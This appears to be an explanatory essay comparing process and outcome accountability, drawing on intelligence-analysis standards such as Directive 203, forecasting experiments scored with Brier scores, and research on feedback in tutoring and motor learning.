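The finding that neither form of accountability is better everywhere still holds, because results differ across experiments far more than chance would explain. The type of task is a plausible reason for these differences, but the best evidence for it comes from experiments that deliberately varied the task, as de Langhe and colleagues did, rather than from sorting unrelated studies afterwards. The figures of −0.48 and 0.96 are too unreliable for a manager to use in choosing between process and outcome accountability.

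## Grading intelligence analysts and forecasters on method or on accuracy

A bank usually finds out within a few years whether a borrower has repaid, but an intelligence agency that estimates whether a foreign government is building a secret weapon may wait decades for the answer or never get it. Analysts also write about events that happen only once, so their managers can't average out luck over many similar cases. Agencies therefore have a strong reason to grade analysts on method, and American agencies have had shared written standards for this since 2007.

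### Missed threats and false alarms

Those standards followed two failures. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 reported in 2004 that the agencies had pieces of information about the plot but had not put them together. It partly blamed a lack of imagination. In October 2002, the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the main judgments about Iraq were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of them.

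The Iraq inquiries criticised the analysts' methods as well as their conclusions. Analysts had relied on an informant code-named Curveball for claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories, without making clear to readers how doubtful his reliability was. They had also treated the assumption that Iraq had kept its old weapons almost as a fact. These are real faults, but the investigators already knew that the analysts had been wrong. Because they reviewed only a failure, they couldn't tell how often the same methods had led to correct conclusions.

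In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers call the effect of this kind of blame on agencies "accountability ping-pong". When critics attack an agency for missing a threat, it becomes quicker to raise the alarm, until they attack it for a false alarm and it becomes more cautious. Tetlock and Mellers argue that this cycle encourages symbolic reforms instead of real ones.

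Suppose an agency investigates 100 suspected weapons programmes, of which 20 are real. It warns the government about 20 of them and is right about 12, so it misses 8 real programmes and raises 8 false alarms. After a scandal about a missed programme, it warns about 40 and is right about 17. It now misses only 3 but raises 23 false alarms. The agency looks more vigilant, but it may be no better than before at telling real programmes from imaginary ones.

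Tetlock and Mellers's remedy is to separate how likely something is from how much it matters. If missing a real programme would be four times as bad as a false alarm, the government should act whenever the probability is above 20 per cent. The government should decide how bad each error would be, while the analyst concentrates on estimating the probability accurately. Tetlock and Mellers proposed scoring the accuracy of these estimates and using the scores to test whether the agencies' hiring, training and incentives worked.

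The agencies mostly took the other route and wrote down what good analysis should look like.

### What Directive 203 requires

A 2004 law created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's website, the law requires the office to assign someone to ensure that finished reports are objective, timely, independent of politics, based on all available sources and consistent with proper tradecraft. The office put these requirements into Intelligence Community Directive 203, now ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments.

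The directive's nine tradecraft standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, consider alternative explanations, show why the matter is relevant to the reader, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier judgments, make accurate judgments, and use visual material where it helps.

Several of these rules would have applied to the Iraq reports. An analyst who relies on an informant must now describe anything that affects the informant's credibility, such as motives or access to the facts. If the argument depends on an assumption, the analyst must state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

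The directive also defines probability words. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Analysts must not state a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Confidence describes the strength of the evidence. An analyst who has examined a coin can have high confidence that the chance of heads is only 50 per cent.

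The rule about accuracy comes closest to outcome accountability, but it requires the most accurate judgments possible "based on the information available", so an analyst who is wrong through bad luck can still satisfy it. It also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. Clear wording, according to the directive, makes it possible to check accuracy later, but nobody is required to check it. Every agency must, however, regularly review its reports against the standards. Directive 203 is therefore mainly a system of process accountability, somewhere between a fixed procedure and a request to explain one's reasoning.

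ODNI also evaluates hundreds of reports from across the agencies, surveys thousands of analysts and managers each year, and interviews hundreds of senior readers. It must report the results to Congress annually.

Some practitioners doubt that the rules have much effect on everyday work. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article on a national security website, supports the standards but warns that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". In another opinion article in The Cipher Brief, someone who has written and edited thousands of assessments estimates that only a tiny percentage of them used the directive's probability framework. The writer adds that analysts often use "likely" and "unlikely", two of the directive's own terms. Analysts may be using these words without the official percentages in mind, and readers can't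 tell when they are.

### Changes since 2015

The nine standards have stayed in place, while the amendments have dealt with enforcement. One amendment, which followed an August 2022 memorandum, made the analytic ombudsman an independent position within ODNI. The ombudsman hears complaints about bias and poor tradecraft. A later amendment requires every agency to train its analysts in the standards each year. The Intelligence Community's website dates the latest revision to June 2023. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes Directive 203 but carries a notice that intelligence policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

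Congress added more monitoring in December 2025. Its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires an annual survey of analytic objectivity across the intelligence agencies. Five agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, must also run their own surveys for two years. These surveys must ask staff whether they see bias or political influence, which kinds of report they think are most prone to it, and whether they have reported their concerns.

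The same law requires training in Directive 203 to be a separate course that covers how to report bias. It also requires a yearly list of every report that someone has complained about to the ombudsman. None of these provisions requires agencies to score whether their forecasts came true.

### Disputed verdicts on method

Political leaders have recently used tradecraft standards to reject reports. In August 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that the team of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, had found that a draft of *Global Trends*, a long-range forecast, violated those standards. The announcement said the draft promoted a political agenda that ran against the president's national security priorities.

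The CIA, under its director John Ratcliffe, has since retracted or revised 19 reports, which an outside advisory board picked out after reviewing hundreds. The CIA said the decision was meant to remove bias and restore objectivity. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, published a commentary objecting that Ratcliffe had offered no evidence that the reports failed objectivity standards.

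In *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, published in The Contrarian, a former senior intelligence officer disputes the decision. He read the redacted versions of three of the reports that the CIA published and found clear judgments, cited sources and no policy advice, as the standards require. He also describes a 2025 CIA review of how the agencies concluded that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election. Ratcliffe presented the review as proof of manipulation, but according to the former officer, it criticised the rushed process and found strong adherence to tradecraft.

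These are opinion pieces by critics, and three redacted reports aren't enough to show whether the other 16 were biased. But the dispute shows a weakness in grading analysts on method. Applying a standard such as objectivity requires judgment, so the people who apply it can find fault with conclusions they dislike, and analysts may learn which conclusions are safe. Tetlock and Mellers wanted accuracy scores partly for this reason, because they thought rival politicians would be more likely to trust a transparent score. Such scores would not have settled this dispute unless the reports had contained checkable forecasts.

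### Whether graders agree

Even graders with no political stake may disagree about whether a report is well reasoned. *Better Together* (Marcoci et al., 2019) tested this with 15 raters and 64 reports on imaginary intelligence problems. The raters used a scoring guide based on Directive 203 and received training in applying it consistently. The reliability of individual ratings was still poor, but it was good to excellent for averages across several raters.

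Reliability here means the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. Suppose it is 0.4 for one rater, so that 60% of the variation comes from who did the rating. If raters make independent errors, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.67 (3 × 0.4, divided by 1 + 2 × 0.4), and the average of five, 0.77.

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters for each report, and they expect real reports to be harder to rate than their imaginary ones. If an agency lets one reviewer grade an analyst, her grade therefore depends partly on which reviewer she gets. Process accountability is supposed to protect people from luck, but it does so only if the grades are reliable.

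Adding raters can't show that the standards measure the right thing. Five reviewers might agree that a report is clear, well sourced and balanced, but its conclusion might be no more likely to be true than a messier report's. Testing the standards would require comparing the ratings with what happened.

### Whether the recommended methods work

Agencies also teach structured analytic techniques, which break an analyst's reasoning into visible steps. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA developed. The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. She marks whether each piece fits each explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The aim is to stop her from looking only for evidence that supports her first guess.

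Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use or not use this technique on a problem with uncertain evidence. The analysts trained in it did not follow all its steps. The evidence was mixed on whether the technique reduced their tendency to favour their first guess, and the technique may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

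A simple version of the technique can lead an analyst to the less likely answer even when she follows it perfectly. Suppose she starts out thinking that a factory is equally likely to make weapons or fertiliser. She then finds three weak clues that are each twice as likely if it makes fertiliser, and one strong clue that is 50 times as likely if it makes weapons. If she counts the clues against each possibility, she finds three against weapons and one against fertiliser, so she chooses fertiliser. But if the clues are independent, the odds favour weapons by about 6 to 1 (50 divided by 2 × 2 × 2).

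This experiment, with fifty analysts working on one problem, is too small to condemn a technique that agencies use in many ways. But it provides little evidence that the technique helps, and an agency should have such evidence before it marks analysts down for not using it.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) raise two broader objections in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*. First, most biases have an opposite, so a technique that makes overconfident analysts more cautious could make others too cautious, and agencies don't measure whether a technique has overcorrected. Second, breaking a problem into parts may add inconsistency. A table with 5 explanations and 10 pieces of evidence requires 50 separate judgments, and the analyst can make a mistake in each. Chang and his co-authors conclude that the techniques have had too little scientific testing for anyone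 to know when they help.

### Scoring forecasts with the Brier score

To grade accuracy fairly, an agency needs a score that rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. The usual choice is the Brier score, which the statistician Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each possible answer, the scorer subtracts the forecast probability from 1 if the answer came true or from 0 if it did not, then squares the differences and adds them up.

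Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75 per cent chance of happening and a 25 per cent chance of not happening. If it happens, each probability is off by 0.25, so her score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Lower scores are better.

| Probability given to the event | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

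A forecaster can't expect to improve her score by exaggerating or hedging. Suppose she believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance. If she says so, she can expect an average score of 0.42. If she says 90 per cent to look decisive, or 50 per cent to look cautious, she can expect a worse average of 0.50.

One score means very little, however. A careful forecaster who says 75 per cent will score a poor 1.125 a quarter of the time, and a manager who blames her for it shows outcome bias. Forecasters also need to answer the same questions, because anyone can score well by predicting only that stable governments will survive another month.

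The score also requires numerical probabilities. If an analyst writes that something is "likely" and it happens, her score could range from 0.08, if she meant 80 percent, to 0.405, if she meant 55 percent.

Mandel and Barnes (2014) showed in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* that an agency's real work can be scored for accuracy. They compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were well calibrated and very good at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

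The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their probabilities were closer to 50 per cent than their knowledge justified. If an analyst gives events a 75 per cent chance and they happen 90 per cent of the time, she should have said 90. Mandel and Barnes found that adjusting the forecasts afterwards in this way removed much of the underconfidence.

This supports the objection that a technique can push analysts too far. Training meant to reduce overconfidence would probably have made these analysts less accurate. A reviewer who graded only their reasoning might have praised their caution, and only a comparison with events showed that it was excessive.

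The study doesn't show why the analysts did well. It had no comparison group working under different rules, so it can't separate the effect of good methods from that of talented staff or easy questions.

### Forecasting world events for ten months

Comparing the two kinds of accountability requires randomly assigning people to one or the other and giving everyone the same questions. Welton Chang, Tetlock, Mellers and others did this in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, published in 2017. Their experiment ran from August 2014 to June 2015 as part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services.

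The 1,850 forecasters were volunteers, mostly American men, and 94 per cent had completed four years of higher education. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could change their forecasts until each question closed. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams.

Everyone in the main groups first took a 90-minute online course that taught guidelines such as checking how often similar events had happened before, updating forecasts as time passed, and learning the rules of the institutions involved. The researchers then told one group that only accuracy would count, another that only the quality of their process would count, and a hybrid group that both would count equally.

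The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it came from activity that the researchers could count. Using the previous three years of the tournament, they looked for behaviour that went along with accuracy and chose four measures:

- how many forecasts a person made on each question
- how many links she included in each written justification
- how often she clicked on news stories on the website
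- how many substantial comments she wrote

The other half came from ratings of forecasters' written justifications. Other trained forecasters, who were not competing with the writers, rated each justification from 1 to 5 on how useful it was and how well it applied the guidelines, without seeing the writer's name or probability estimate. Each justification had about 11 raters on average, well above the three that Marcoci and colleagues recommend.

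To compare the groups, the researchers averaged all the forecasts within each group every day and scored the average.

| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a justification that led the reader to update |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate. On a question with two possible answers, a forecaster would score 0.277 by giving the correct answer a 63 per cent chance and 0.330 by giving it a 59 per cent chance. The outcome and process groups differed by 0.23 standard deviations, a difference psychologists would call small.

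The difference was smaller still among individual forecasters. Process-accountable forecasters scored 0.018 worse on average than outcome-accountable ones, a barely statistically significant difference. They were not significantly worse on another measure of error, which does not square the differences. Hybrid forecasters did about as well as outcome-accountable ones.

The groups' averages may have differed more than their members did because averaging cancels errors only when people make different ones. Suppose two people give an event a 90 and a 50 per cent chance, and it happens. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.5, an average of 0.26. Their average forecast, 70 per cent, gets a better score of 0.18. If both had said 70 per cent, averaging would not have improved their score. Perhaps people graded on following the same guidelines made more similar mistakes. This is only a guess, since the researchers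 calculated the individual and group scores in different ways.

The researchers had expected process accountability to help at first, when people were still learning, and outcome accountability to work better later. But individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and the outcome group was more accurate on later ones, as expected. An hour-long experiment, like most of the laboratory ones, would probably have missed this difference.

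The study also claims that any kind of accountability is better than none. The average forecast of a group with no accountability scored 0.411, worse than the 0.282 for an outcome-accountable group on the same separate website. But the report is inconsistent about whether the researchers assigned people on that website at random, and the results section states they did not. The group with no accountability also received no training or feedback, and learning how one's forecasts turned out could improve later ones even if nobody else saw the score. This comparison is therefore much weaker than the one between the three main groups.

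### Persuading readers without informing them better

The most useful finding is about people who read the forecasters' justifications. The researchers recorded whether these readers then changed their own forecasts and whether the changes made the forecasts more accurate. For example, a reader who lowered her forecast from 30 to 20 per cent for an event that never happened improved her score from 0.18 to 0.08.

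Process accountability made writers more persuasive. Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6 per cent of readings when the writer was process-accountable, and 8.2 per cent when the writer was outcome-accountable. But each change improved accuracy by about the same amount in both cases.

Their readers still benefited overall. Across all the groups, 85 per cent of changes were improvements. At that rate, 1,000 readings of process-accountable justifications would lead to about 90 improvements and 16 mistakes, compared with about 70 and 12 for outcome-accountable ones. Persuasion was useful because the writers were usually right. If most of the advice had been wrong, the more persuasive group would have done more harm, and the same danger arises with explanations written by AI systems.

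In this experiment, the group that wrote the most convincing justifications made the least accurate forecasts. If an agency grades reports on clarity and argument, a policymaker may find an analyst's reports more convincing after a year and mistakenly assume that her judgments have become more accurate.

### Whether the process score was a fair test

A defender of process accountability can object that the experiment tested only one score. The researchers largely accept this. They had only one chance to design each system, and they say better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group.

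Half of the process score measured activity, such as clicking on news stories, which is closer to effort than to method. These measures had predicted accuracy in earlier years, but perhaps only because keen, careful forecasters tend to read a lot. Rewarding people for reading doesn't necessarily make them careful. Rewarding people for using the guidelines may not make them accurate either. In all three groups, people who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate.

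Gaming the score probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers didn't tell forecasters exactly which activities counted, so forecasters couldn't easily raise their scores with pointless clicks. But this secrecy also made the score less useful to honest forecasters. Those with low scores learned that their process was poor but not exactly what to change, even though the main advantage of process feedback is supposed to be that people can act on it.

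The groups also received different amounts of feedback. The outcome group got accuracy scores about three times a month, as questions closed, while the process group got process scores once a month. Process-accountable forecasters could see how each question had turned out, but they did not receive detailed Brier scores until the season ended. Some of the outcome group's growing advantage may come from better information about their mistakes rather than from the pressure to be accurate.

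The course may have been too weak for a good test. The average forecast of an outcome-accountable group that never took it scored 0.269, no worse than the trained group's 0.277. The researchers reply that the guidelines had improved accuracy in earlier years of the tournament. But if following the guidelines added little to a group's accuracy that year, rewarding people for following them could hardly have added much.

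Dropout is a smaller concern. Among people who worked alone, 86 per cent of the outcome group and 78 per cent of the process group stayed to the end. If the least committed people left, the process group's higher dropout would have made that group look better than it was.

Each group also did best on what its own score rewarded. The outcome group was graded on accuracy and was the most accurate, while the process group was graded partly on how useful readers found its reasons and was the most persuasive. An agency that cares mainly about accuracy can reasonably take this as a reason to score accuracy, even though the competition was uneven.

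The hybrid group's results are the best guide for such an agency. Individually, its members were about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone, and their justifications were nearly as persuasive as the process group's. This suggests that grading people's reasoning did little harm as long as accuracy counted too. The researchers tested only equal weights for reasoning and accuracy, so nobody knows whether a 20 per cent weight on accuracy would have worked as well.

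The result may not apply to all intelligence work. The tournament's questions had definite answers within months, but an analyst who studies a country's nuclear plans over 20 years gets almost no feedback. Forecasting world events also differs from the simpler tasks in which process accountability has done well. The volunteers did not face angry politicians when they were wrong, so the experiment can't show how outcome accountability would affect analysts who fear for their careers.

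### What written reasons reveal about accuracy

If written reasons contain reliable signs of good forecasting, an agency could use them while it waits for results. Karvetski and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Forecasting Rationales Reveal About Thinking Patterns of Top Geopolitical Forecasters?*, looked for such signs in several forecasting tournaments, using computer analysis of text. The best forecasters more often weighed opposing considerations and compared the question with similar past events. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also made people's written reasons more like those of the best forecasters.

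*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied forecasts of world events and company earnings, and found that a computer model could predict forecasters' skill from their language alone. Written reasons therefore contain some information about accuracy, even if the readers in the tournament experiment were not always persuaded by the parts that indicate it.

These signs are of limited use for judging a single forecast. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) reviewed many ways to identify good forecasters, including their activity, their written reasons and their intelligence test scores. Measures that did not use past accuracy typically had a correlation of about 0.20 with accuracy, which accounts for only 4 per cent of the differences in accuracy between forecasters.

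The signs might also stop predicting accuracy once people's grades depended on them. An analyst who knows her reviewers look for opposing considerations can add a paragraph that begins "on the other hand" after she has made up her mind. An agency could check for this by regularly comparing its grades for reasoning with the Brier scores of resolved forecasts. If the analysts with the best grades were no more accurate than the rest, the agency would know its reviewers were rewarding the wrong things.

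## Feedback on method and feedback on results in learning a skill

The accuracy scores in the forecasting tournament were used to judge the forecasters, and they also gave the forecasters information they could use to improve. Feedback is information about one's own performance. A loan officer can get it without being held accountable, for example by privately looking up how many of her borrowers defaulted. She can also be held accountable without getting feedback, if her manager bases her bonus on a default rate he never shows her.

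The purpose of feedback can change its effect. *Administrative and Developmental Functions in Performance Appraisals* (Stephan and Dorfman, 1989) compared feedback in an administrative format, which employers use to decide pay and promotion, with feedback in a developmental format, which aims to help people improve. Administrative feedback improved people's accuracy but not their speed, while developmental feedback did the reverse. People may take more care to avoid mistakes when they expect to be judged, though one experiment is weak evidence for that explanation.

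### Results, reasoning and movement

With outcome feedback, a learner finds out how her judgment turned out, for example, that the borrower defaulted. With cognitive feedback, she finds out about the reasoning behind it, for example, that she gives too much weight to a borrower's income and too little to his debts.

Researchers who study movement use a similar pair of terms. Knowledge of results is information about what a movement achieved, for example that a dart landed 4 centimetres left of the bullseye. Knowledge of performance is information about the movement itself, for example that the thrower dropped her elbow.

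### Why a result may not show what to change

A wrong answer doesn't show which step went wrong. The computer scientist Kurt VanLehn illustrates this with a tutoring session in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (2011), a talk on intelligent tutoring systems (ITS), programs that help students while they work on a problem. In the session's problem, 40 per cent of the apples in a basket have worms, 25 per cent are rotten inside, and the two are independent. The student has to find the chance that an apple has a worm but isn't rotten.

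Suppose a student should multiply 0.4 by 0.75 to get 30 per cent, but multiplies 0.4 by 0.25 and answers 10 per cent. If he learns only that his answer is wrong, he may conclude that he shouldn't have multiplied, which was correct. Developers face the same difficulty when they train AI models using feedback only on final answers. In VanLehn's example, a student writes "worm and rot", the tutor tells him to check "rot", and he corrects it at once.

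Luck makes it even harder to learn from results. Suppose a dart thrower aims correctly, but her darts scatter to the left and right with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. One lands 4 centimetres to the left, so she moves her aim 4 centimetres to the right, although it was already correct. If she does this after every throw, each miss combines the random error of that throw with the random error of the one before, and the standard deviation rises to about 4.2 centimetres (3 × √2). If she instead corrects by the average miss after every nine throws, it rises only to about 3.2 centimetres.

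But if her aim really is 10 centimetres off, she should correct it quickly. She can't tell from one dart whether her aim is off or she just threw it badly, but a coach watching her arm might be able to.

### Telling people how to weigh the evidence

Feedback on results can even hurt the performance of people who already know what to do. Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973), in *Negative Effects of Outcome-Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, asked people to predict an outcome from several cues that were imperfectly related to it. People given information about how the cues worked did worse if they also saw the correct answer after each prediction.

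One explanation is that knowing a rule and applying it consistently are different skills. Psychologists in this tradition measure accuracy as the correlation between a person's judgments and the outcomes. In the simplest case, this correlation is the product of three numbers: how well the cues can predict the outcome, how closely the person's weights on the cues match the best ones, and how consistently she applies her weights.

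Suppose the best possible formula's predictions correlate 0.9 with loan repayment, and a loan officer's weights are exactly right on average. If her consistency is 0.95, her judgments will correlate about 0.86 with repayment (0.9 × 1 × 0.95). If she adjusts her weights after every surprising default and her consistency falls to 0.7, the correlation drops to 0.63, even though she knows as much as before.

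*Effects of Cognitive Feedback on Performance* (Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor, 1989) reviewed research on which kinds of cognitive feedback help. It separated information about the task, such as how strongly debts predict default, from information about a person's own judgments, such as how much weight she gives to debts. The benefit seemed to come from information about the task. Telling people only how they had weighed the cues helped them little.

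This limits what feedback on method can do. A loan officer who learns that she gives debts a weight of 20 per cent can't improve unless somebody also tells her that 40 per cent would be better. Someone must have worked that out, usually by studying the results of many loans. So cognitive feedback often works because it passes on what other people have learned from outcomes, and learners don't have to repeat the same mistakes.

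### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), distinguished kind from wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate, quick and plentiful, and the situations people learn from resemble the ones they will face later. In a wicked one, feedback is missing, late or misleading. Chess is a kind environment because the rules never change and players soon find out who won.

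Hogarth gives the example of a physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before patients had symptoms. He felt patients' tongues as he went round the ward, and many of them later fell ill, probably because he was spreading the disease with his hands. Each patient he infected made his record look better, so feedback on outcomes would not have corrected him, but someone who checked his method could have told him to wash his hands.

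Bank lending is a wicked learning environment because defaults arrive late and refused loans leave no repayment record. If a loan officer wrongly believes that taxi drivers don't repay, and so never lends to one, she will never see results that could correct her. The bank could test her belief by approving a small random sample of the applicants she would refuse.

Feedback on method is not necessarily better in a wicked environment, where results are misleading, because the people giving it may have learned from the same results. For example, an older physician could have taught students to predict typhoid by feeling patients' tongues, when his predictions came true only because his hands spread the disease.

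### Tutors that respond to each step

Tutoring programs allow a fairly close comparison between feedback on method and feedback on results. With an answer-based tutor, a student works on paper, types in a final answer and gets feedback or hints on it. With a step-based tutor, the student also enters the intermediate steps, such as each equation in a physics problem, and gets feedback on each one. In what VanLehn calls substep-based tutoring, the student also discusses the reasoning behind a step with the program.

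VanLehn's 2011 review compared these programs with each other, with human tutors, and with teaching the same material without tutoring. VanLehn gives these averages, where a positive number favours the first method named:

| Comparison | Number of effects | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based tutor and no tutor | 165 | 0.31 |
| Step-based tutor and no tutor | 28 | 0.76 |
| Substep-based tutor and no tutor | 26 | 0.40 |
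| Human tutor and no tutor | 10 | 0.79 |
| Step-based and answer-based tutor | 2 | 0.40 |
| Substep-based and answer-based tutor | 6 | 0.32 |
| Substep-based and step-based tutor | 11 | 0.16 |
| Human and step-based tutor | 10 | 0.21 |

The average effects of step-based tutors (0.76) and answer-based tutors (0.31) are hard to compare directly because they come from different experiments, with different subjects, students and tests. The figure for answer-based tutors also seems to rest on much older programs, since *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) traces it to a 1991 review of 165 studies.

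The direct comparisons are more trustworthy, but there are very few. Only two compare a step-based tutor with an answer-based one, and only one of those found a statistically reliable difference. Adding the six comparisons for substep-based tutors gives a simple average gain of 0.34, which is useful if it is real, but eight results are a weak basis for a general rule. *Plateau study*, from the American research centre LearnLab, describes a plan for a better test. LearnLab's researchers knew of no single experiment that had compared a human tutor, an intelligent tutoring system and older computer-aided instruction.

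The review gives clearer evidence that making feedback more detailed eventually stops helping, since a student who knows which step is wrong can often work out why. VanLehn and his colleagues built a version of Andes, a step-based physics tutor, that discussed students' conceptual mistakes with them instead of showing a short text. Students did better with the discussions in one early study, but it had not properly matched what the two versions taught. Three more studies, with 26, 21 and 12 students, found no advantage. They were too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the larger set of comparisons in the table also shows little gain.

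### Later reviews of tutoring programs

Kulik and Fletcher found a larger benefit than many other reviewers. In 50 evaluations, intelligent tutoring systems raised test scores by a median of 0.66 standard deviations over conventional teaching, enough to move an average student to the 75th percentile. But the gain was much smaller in the nine evaluations that used only standardised tests, averaging 0.11 standard deviations. Most of the rest used locally written tests, which probably matched the programs' teaching more closely.

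The same review describes other reviews that found almost no benefit, including one of school mathematics with an average effect of 0.05. More recently, *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 studies from American schools and found an average effect of 0.27. Whether a program provided worked examples was among the best predictors of how much students gained, which suggests that showing students a correct method matters as well as marking their own.

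These averages don't isolate the value of feedback on steps, because the programs also choose problems, give hints and add practice. A closer comparison is with computer tutors that lack these features. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* (Létourneau, Deslandes Martineau and Charland, 2025) covers 28 studies with 4,597 students. The effects were generally positive, but weaker when the comparison group used a non-intelligent tutoring system. Feedback on steps probably helps, but by less than the gap between 0.76 and 0.31 suggests.

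### When feedback lowers performance

Feedback of any kind can also lower performance. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative.

Some of these negative results must be due to chance, since small experiments often miss a real benefit. If feedback always had a true effect of 0.41, and each effect was measured with about 39 observations, half of them from people who received feedback, chance would make roughly one result in ten negative. More than a third were negative, which chance can't easily explain, so some kinds of feedback probably do make people perform worse.

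Kluger and DeNisi propose that feedback helps less when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. A loan officer who is told "You left out his credit card debt" thinks about the file, while one who is told "You are one of our weakest officers" thinks about her reputation and her job. If they are right, useful information may help less when a manager delivers it as part of a verdict on the employee, which is a reason to hold some conversations about method well away from the annual review.

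Later research on education supports the idea that the content of feedback matters. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined 435 studies and found an average effect of 0.48. Feedback that explained the task and how to approach it had much larger effects than simple rewards and punishments. These effects mostly come from different studies, so other differences in teaching may explain part of the gap.

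More explanation does not always help. *Does Student Learning Rate Depend on Feedback Type and Prior Knowledge?*, a study of a chemistry tutor, found that students learned faster when told whether a step was right, regardless of how much they knew at the start. Messages that explained the next step before the student had made any mistake were associated with slower learning. The researchers suggest that these messages were too vague for beginners and redundant for everyone else. Struggling students may also have received more of them, so the messages may not have caused the slower learning.

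### How often to report results

People learning a movement may rely too much on being told how they did. Winstein and Schmidt (1990), in *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning*, gave some learners their results after every attempt and others after only half their attempts. Those who had received fewer results did better on a later test without feedback. The usual explanation is that constant feedback stops people from learning to sense their own errors. It may also lead them to make needless corrections, as when a dart thrower changes her aim after every throw.

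This finding became standard advice for coaches, but it now looks doubtful. *Meta-Analysis of the Reduced Relative Feedback Frequency Effect on Motor Learning and Performance* (McKay and colleagues, 2022) pooled the experiments and found no reliable benefit from telling learners their results less often. A coach therefore has no strong reason to withhold results, although she may still want to discourage learners from reacting to each one.

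### Learning the method first

If results are confusing at first and useful later, learners might do best to concentrate on method first and results later. Zimmerman and Kitsantas (1997), in *Developmental Phases in Self-Regulation*, tested this with 90 high school girls learning to throw darts. Some concentrated on the steps of a good throw, some on their score, and some on the steps first and then the score. Those who switched threw best at the end, followed by those who concentrated only on the steps, and then those who concentrated only on their score. Girls who were more satisfied with their throws and more confident in their skill also tended to find darts more interesting.

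The experiment varied the girls' goals but not their feedback, since they could all see where their darts landed. It suggests that beginners should not make a good result their main aim too early, but it gives no reason to hide results from them.

Related studies had similar results. Zimmerman and Kitsantas (1996), in *Self-regulated learning of a motoric skill*, found that among 50 girls throwing darts, those with process goals did better than those with goals about the result. Kitsantas and Zimmerman (1998), in *Self-regulation of motoric learning*, found that strategies, goals and keeping practice records improved skill and motivation in another 90 girls.

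They extended the idea to writing. According to TIE, a website for international schools, they taught 84 students to combine choppy sentences in three steps: circle the new words, cross out repetitions, and join what is left. The students then practised with different goals. In the results, published in 1999, the students who did best were again those who shifted their goal, from following the steps to writing concise sentences.

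That is a loose replication with a very different skill, but the same two researchers ran all four studies, the groups were small, and the practice was short. The 1997 experiment divided 90 girls among three kinds of goal, so each kind had at most 30 girls on average. A large preregistered study by another team would be much better evidence. Darts and sentence combining also suit this approach unusually well because a teacher can state a good method in a few steps.

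Another experiment suggests that a method learned early can carry over to a new subject. VanLehn describes a tutor called Pyrenees, which made students solve probability problems by a fixed strategy: choose an unknown quantity, find a principle that contains it, write the equation, and repeat for any new unknowns. A comparison group used Andes, which checked steps but did not require a strategy. Both groups then used Andes to learn physics. The Pyrenees group did better by 1.17 standard deviations in probability and 1.28 in physics, where they no longer had to follow the strategy.

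The effects are very large, and 0.69 of the advantage in physics was already present on the test before the physics training. Perhaps the strategy helped on that test too, or the groups differed in some other way. The experiment also compared two kinds of help with method, so it doesn't show when students should start to concentrate on results.

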